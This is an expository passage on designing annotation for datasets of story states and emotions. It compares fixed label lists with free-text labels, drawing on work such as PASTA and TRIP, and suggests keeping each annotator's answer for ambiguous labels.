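Annotators can disagree even when they choose from a fixed list. Rashkin and colleagues gave annotators fixed categories for emotions, and agreement was low. Ghosh and colleagues let PASTA's annotators write anything, and other people rated the results favorably. The results differ partly because PASTA's annotators could choose a state that was clear, while those labelling emotions had to consider every category. The subject also matters. Whether a lid was loose is easier to judge than whether Priya was offended, with or without a fixed list.

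A fixed list makes it easier to notice omissions and count errors, whereas a person or another model has to judge each freely worded statement. But someone checking the dinner story could confirm that all of TRIP's labels were right and still not know why Priya's praise was odd.

The fixed list seems the better choice where the common failures are known, as with household appliances. For a wider range of texts, a designer could combine the two, as Tandon and colleagues did when they offered annotators 51 attributes and let them add others. The listed attributes would cover most changes and allow automatic checks, and people would judge only the rest. Keeping every annotator's answer instead of a single gold label would also help with labels like "offended". If six of ten annotators think Priya is offended and four think she is worried, a system that chooses "worried" should not count as simply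 wrong.
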